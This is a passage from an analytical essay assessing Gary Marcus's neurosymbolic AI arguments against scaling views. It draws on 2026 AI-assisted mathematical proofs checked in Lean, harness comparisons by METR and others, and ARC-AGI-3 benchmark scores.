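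Other results from 2026 fit Marcus's claim better. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, discusses a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map made of polynomials can be reversed. The AI "seems to have combined" learned intuition with extensive computational search. That would resemble AlphaGo, but the essay's wording is tentative. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof that smooth fluid flows can break down in finite time. The method is to compute an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. Ordinary code supplied part of the argument, so under the broad definition a symbolic system helped to find the proof, although the code did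 not perform logical reasoning.

### Marcus's reading of the Riemann hypothesis

Lean is much more prominent in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, already contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof.

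Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and wrote that Claude had needed extensive guidance from Alpöge. It had also relied heavily on Lean, which Marcus calls a special-purpose symbolic AI solving system, and on Mathlib, which people had built up over years to more than two million lines. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. To Marcus, the proof felt like Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalize to much else.

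Marcus is right about the human guidance. Alpöge writes that he combined two ideas in a simplified "toy setting" and steered the work towards the right analogous situation in the real problem. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge singled out as astonishing Claude's suggestion of how many times to repeat a key construction. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage guessed that the success came partly from Alpöge's skill and partly from better models and more computation. The guidance counts against the idea that AGI has arrived, but it has no bearing on whether AI needs symbols, because a human expert is not a symbolic AI system.

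Lean's part in the discovery is less certain. Alpöge credits the main ideas to himself and Claude, and writes that they "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that Lean was used to check them. An earlier result was also formalized after it was found. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Two mathematicians then studied the argument while Claude worked with another employee to produce a Lean version.

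Still, checking can help find a proof when the argument is very long. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of its steps right and its errors are independent. The chance that an argument of 10,000 steps contains no error is then 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If a checker flags each bad step, the model can retry it and go on. Lean also includes automated solvers that fill in small steps. Marcus could reasonably argue that nobody would have reached a reliable proof of this size without such help, although that would not mean Lean supplied the ideas.

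"Brute force" fits the evidence poorly. Marcus cited a proof length of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later called a joke; the real figure was about 60,000, as Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both numbers measure the length of the write-up, not the amount of search behind it. Three days after Marcus's post, a team at Anthropic working with Claude published a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves the same theorems. More than 99% of the original code was therefore unnecessary, and its length is poor evidence of how Claude found the argument. Claude is also a general language model that people use for many other things, whereas Deep Blue was built for chess.

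The comparison with Deep Blue is more useful as a point about domains. Chess has exact rules and mathematics has exact proofs, but a business plan has neither. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accepts a version of this point but draws the opposite conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argues that the methods should generalize to anything people can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. He and Marcus disagree mostly about how much of the world is testable. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had also made the comparison with Deep Blue in September, after OpenAI announced its own Navier–Stokes result. De Toffoli and Duede quote his remark in *After Math* (2026) and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess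 and Go.

### A five-page proof

Twelve days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic published a much shorter proof that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, the infinite-dimensional counterparts of matrices. Every complex matrix has an eigenvector, a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, so the line through that vector stays in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must likewise keep some smaller, nonzero closed subspace in place. The answer is no, and the counterexample takes five pages, as Antipov reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026).

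Anthropic credits the paper and its Lean version to an internal Claude model and says its researchers read and confirmed the work. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof separately, and three independent checkers accepted it. The case supports Lean's usefulness as a checker, but Lean is less necessary here than in the Riemann proof because specialists can read the five-page paper themselves.

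A Lean check certifies the Lean code, which need not follow the written argument, so people still have a reason to read that argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, where the formal proof and the written proof did not correspond. Alpöge's release had no written proof, so this problem did not arise. For the invariant subspace paper, Lean establishes that the theorem is true, but a reader has to confirm that the paper's five pages explain why.

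## How do scaling proponents answer, and what follows for AGI?

Researchers who favor scaling also count AlphaGo as a success for their approach. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), made the best-known version of this argument three years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

### Search as a method that scales

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use ever cheaper computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Sutton argues that building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up computation instead. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit. In Go, one of his examples, researchers spent years using special features of the game to avoid search, and had much greater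 success once they combined search with learning from self-play.

Marcus counts the same search as symbolic, and under most definitions he is right. Tree search is both general and symbolic, so the two descriptions are compatible. Scientific American summarizes Sutton's essay as saying that data and computing power have repeatedly outdone symbolic methods. That can't be true of Deep Blue, Sutton's chess example, which relied on massive search and hardly any learning. The magazine also cites Stockfish, which pairs a neural network with a tree of moves, as evidence that the essay downplays symbols, but in Sutton's terms Stockfish is search plus learning.

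Marcus and Sutton disagree mainly about how much knowledge designers should build in. Sutton lists space, objects and symmetries among the things they should leave out. AlphaGo Zero beat a version with handcrafted features, and AlphaFold 3 became more accurate with less built-in geometry. Both results fit his view. AlphaFold 2 fits it less well, because its built-in geometry made up for a shortage of protein structures determined in the laboratory, which cheaper computation doesn't supply. Sutton could answer, as he wrote in 2019, that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. But that would make his lesson hard to test, because any success of built-in knowledge could be called temporary before anything had replaced it.

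In November 2025 Sutton told Nature, in a feature that Scientific American reprinted, that the lesson of his 2019 essay still applied and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." He conflates symbolic methods with handcrafted ones, which his essay had kept separate, since the tree search he praised there is symbolic but needs little handcrafting.

### Hinton's engine and LeCun's gradients

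Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, objects to hybrids in principle. According to Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Hinton told a G7 audience in 2018 that combining networks with symbols was like adding electricity to a gasoline engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton said recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside." Marcus replies that OpenAI put programs inside when it gave its models a Python interpreter in 2023. AlphaGo already included a search program two years before Hinton spoke.

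Hinton's comparison makes more sense as a forecast. Hybrid cars work, but they may be a stage on the way to something simpler. The chess network that plays without search is some evidence that hybrid AI could follow the same path, although the network learned from a program that searches.

LeCun objects that discrete logic doesn't fit gradient-based learning. Suppose a network gives move A a probability of 0.61 and move B 0.39, and the program plays the likelier move. Raising A to 0.62 doesn't change the choice, so the gradient is zero and training can't use it to improve the network. At 0.5 the choice flips abruptly, so there is no usable gradient there either. A rule that a system either satisfies or breaks has the same problem.

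AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem by training its network to match the search's visit counts, which it treats as fixed targets, so no gradient has to pass through the search. Another solution is to calculate with probabilities, as De Smet and De Raedt do in their example of the mathematics department. If the network's probability for coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of the whole sentence rises from 0.76 to about 0.81, so there is a gradient to train on.

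So LeCun's remark is too strong, and Marcus had reason to call it a failure of imagination. But both solutions require a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero needed a full search for every move of its training games. In probabilistic logic, a problem with 30 yes-or-no symbols requires adding up the probabilities of more than a billion possible worlds, unless its structure allows shortcuts. LeCun is also an awkward ally for scaling proponents, since he now agrees with Marcus that pure language models are not an adequate route to AGI.

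### Does running Python count?

Marcus's 2025 essay on o3 and Grok 4 annoyed many programmers because he counted a language model with a Python interpreter as a win for neurosymbolic AI. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter called this a surrender, writing that if Python is enough, the big AI companies have been "winning" for Marcus's side since 2022. Another accused him of retreating from an earlier claim that language models were simply the wrong approach, but backed down after other users quoted passages from 2001, 2018 and 2022 in which Marcus had asked for hybrids. Marcus has consistently wanted hybrids, but his label may still be too broad, since the complaint that it now covers almost everything remains unanswered.

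Some neurosymbolic researchers try to limit the use of the label. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, points out that writing a network in Python or giving it symbols as input and output does not make it neurosymbolic. He does count an agent that writes and then executes code as neurosymbolic, but he thinks that running such code without a formal semantics (an exact account of what the code means) justifies people's worries about the safety of agents.

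The breadth of the label would matter less if Marcus could show that symbolic tools cause the gains. In his 2025 essay he relied on a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model, which showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. Without tools, the gains from extra training computation were leveling off, and adding tools raised the scores sharply. But the tools included internet access as well as Python, and looking up a fact on the web is more like AlphaFold's database search than like symbolic reasoning.

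The Tower of Hanoi is a cleaner test. The player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a few lines of code can solve the puzzle for any n. Apple researchers asked language models to solve it without writing code, and the models failed at eight disks, which need 255 moves. Another group got much better results by letting the models use code.

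Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes Tufts University's robot version of the puzzle. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of trials with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which were not in its training, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of trials, while the neural models never finished. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. As Marcus says, its designers had built it for this purpose.

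Hybrids can also learn from less training data. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who combines neural vision with symbolic reasoning about objects, told Scientific American that a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to answer questions about a scene with 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many, the hybrid reaches 92%.

Case and Danger give a less specialized example in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their solver for ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, contains no neural network and scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. When they combined it with the neural solver that had won the previous year's contest, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The earlier winning score was 24.03%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, so the symbolic part probably helped.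 The best result of 2026 was much higher, at 91.25%.

### Is it the model or the harness?

In April 2026, Marcus made his boldest claim about language models when he wrote that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He pointed to its leaked source code, which included a 3,167-line function with 486 branch points, places where the program can take different paths. This code is part of Claude Code's harness, the ordinary software around a language model that runs its tools, manages its memory and calls it repeatedly. Marcus has since written on X that he does not see the labs' use of harnesses as a failure.

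Claude Code improved while Anthropic was changing both the model and the harness, so its success alone can't show which was responsible. Isolating the harness's effect requires holding the model fixed and swapping the harness. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, did this for Claude Opus 4.5 in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It compared Claude Code with ReAct, a very simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. The measure was the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

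To see how much the result depended on the particular tasks, METR recalculated it on many random resamplings of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct, a simple loop, in 50.7% of them. OpenAI's harness, Codex, running GPT-5, beat METR's own harness in only 14.5%. METR worried that Claude Code might need more text to work with, but quadrupling its budget barely changed the result. Claude Code might still be better in ordinary use, where a person often checks on it. ReAct is also a harness with tools, so METR did not test what Opus 4.5 could do without any. But if Claude Code's success came from its elaborate code, it should have beaten the simple loop.

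Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger effects. He ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst harnesses were 28 percentage points apart on the harder tasks when he excluded runs affected by a software fault, and 14 points apart when he included them. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness, but the results contradicted this.

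This is better evidence for Marcus than METR's, but the simple harness, again ReAct, had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. The more elaborate harnesses also worked largely by prompting the same model to write a plan first or to rate its own progress. An engineer has to program that routine, but the network produces the plans and ratings.

ARC-AGI-3 allows a comparison of both factors. It consists of small games without instructions, whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. The standard harness gives models no tools.

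OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two weaknesses of that harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for a later model with and without a similar change.

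| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning and summarizes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | no official score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no official score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The rise from 0.4% to 70.3% in the standard column must come mostly from better models. The comparison is imperfect, since ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a change to the default prompt when the leading score was still 1.5%. The second harness also produces large gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95% with the company's own harness.

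Marcus is right that the software around a model can matter enormously. But OpenAI's two changes preserve the model's memory of its own reasoning. They don't supply the rules of the games, a planner or logic, so calling them symbolic AI does little to explain why they work.

### Symbols that the model writes itself

The text GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing is more relevant to Marcus's case. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact notation for each game. One plan read "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2; shorten 8 to 1", where the first number in each pair identifies a mechanism by its color and the second is its new length. In a separate test that let it run code, the model wrote a maze solver and programs that handled combat and predicted patrol movements.

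In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of a world. He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and that he expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Astra supports his view that symbols are useful for reasoning, but it doesn't support building them in, because no designer wrote the notation or the maze solver. In 2019, Sutton asked for agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and Astra fits that description quite well.

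AlphaGo's kind of search has been hard to apply to language models. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described trying to train a language model with AlphaGo-style tree search. The team had the model break its answers into steps and used a second network to judge which steps were promising. A typical Go position has at most a few hundred legal moves, whereas a language model chooses each piece of a word from more than 100,000 options. When the team limited the branching, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. The judging network was also hard to train. R1's successful training used no tree search, but it did use the rule-based scoring that Marcus counts as neurosymbolic.

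Progress that doesn't come from scaling doesn't always support Marcus, either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computation to the recent growth in what models can do. This counts against the view that computation alone is enough. But a better algorithm may just be a better way to train a neural network, and Kaplan still considered computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

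### Two routes to AGI

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus set out four steps towards more robust AI: a hybrid architecture; a large store of knowledge, including abstract and causal knowledge, some of it built in; a way of reasoning with that knowledge; and internal models of the world that the system keeps up to date. If someone in a story puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room, a system with such a model should still represent the key as being in the drawer three pages later. A Python interpreter helps with only part of this programme. In his 2025 essay, Marcus wrote that AGI would need far closer integration than adding an interpreter to a language model, and that keeping language models at the core might be a mistake.

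d'Avila Garcez proposes a different hybrid route, in which engineers repeatedly extract rules from a partly trained network, reason with them and put the results back. A network might learn from pictures of towers that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Once extracted, the rule holds for towers of any height, and the system can reuse it for comparing numbers. This is the kind of generalization that Marcus's networks lacked in 1998. But d'Avila Garcez admits that extracting knowledge from something as large as a language model is daunting, "if not impossible".

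Scaling proponents expect general learners to acquire such rules, or to write and call the tools they need, without designers specifying them. If they are right, handcrafted parts should keep disappearing from the best systems, as they did between AlphaGo and MuZero. Marcus expects unreliable reasoning and invented facts to persist in open-ended work until someone builds the missing parts. At the end of 2024, he made a bet on this with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The bet covers ten tasks, and in early September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them.

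The tools Astra built support the scaling side's prediction, at least in games with fixed rules and clear goals. ARC Prize warns that such games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. There is less evidence from open-ended work, where success is harder to measure.

Expert opinion in 2025 was closer to Marcus's view. According to Scientific American, most respondents to the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought human-level intelligence would take a heavy dose of symbolic AI, not neural networks alone. They answered before that summer's Olympiad gold medals and the 2026 results, so some may have changed their minds. The survey question also leaves open whether people would have to build the symbolic part or a network could learn it.

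### Advice to funders and a forecast about the bubble

Marcus would rather see another trillion dollars spent on new hybrid approaches than on language models. He suspects that huge data center projects such as Stargate rest on a mistaken idea of what drives progress. Sutton, by contrast, warns that handcrafting knowledge takes researchers' time away from general methods. The experiments suggest that the right choice depends on the problem. A purpose-built hybrid is a good investment when people already know the rules and either data or energy is scarce, as in the robot puzzle. The case for hybrids is weaker for general assistants, because a model that can write its own planner benefits less from a built-in one.

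Marcus also made a financial forecast in July 2024, writing that he fully expected the generative AI bubble to begin to burst within 12 months. He argued partly that the technology had reached a plateau and that no company had a lasting advantage over its rivals. July 2025 passed without a collapse. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, admitted in November that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected, but thought the bubble now seemed to be popping. Over the previous six months, the chip maker Nvidia had lost 29% of its market value, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had lost 54%.

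Marcus's forecast was wrong about the timing, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that the plateau he described in 2024 did not last. Even if the bubble is now bursting, that would be weak evidence for or against neurosymbolic AI. Marcus blames high costs, price competition and a change of leadership at Nvidia, which would hurt a company whatever kind of AI it sold. By his own definition, Anthropic's Claude Code is also a neurosymbolic product.
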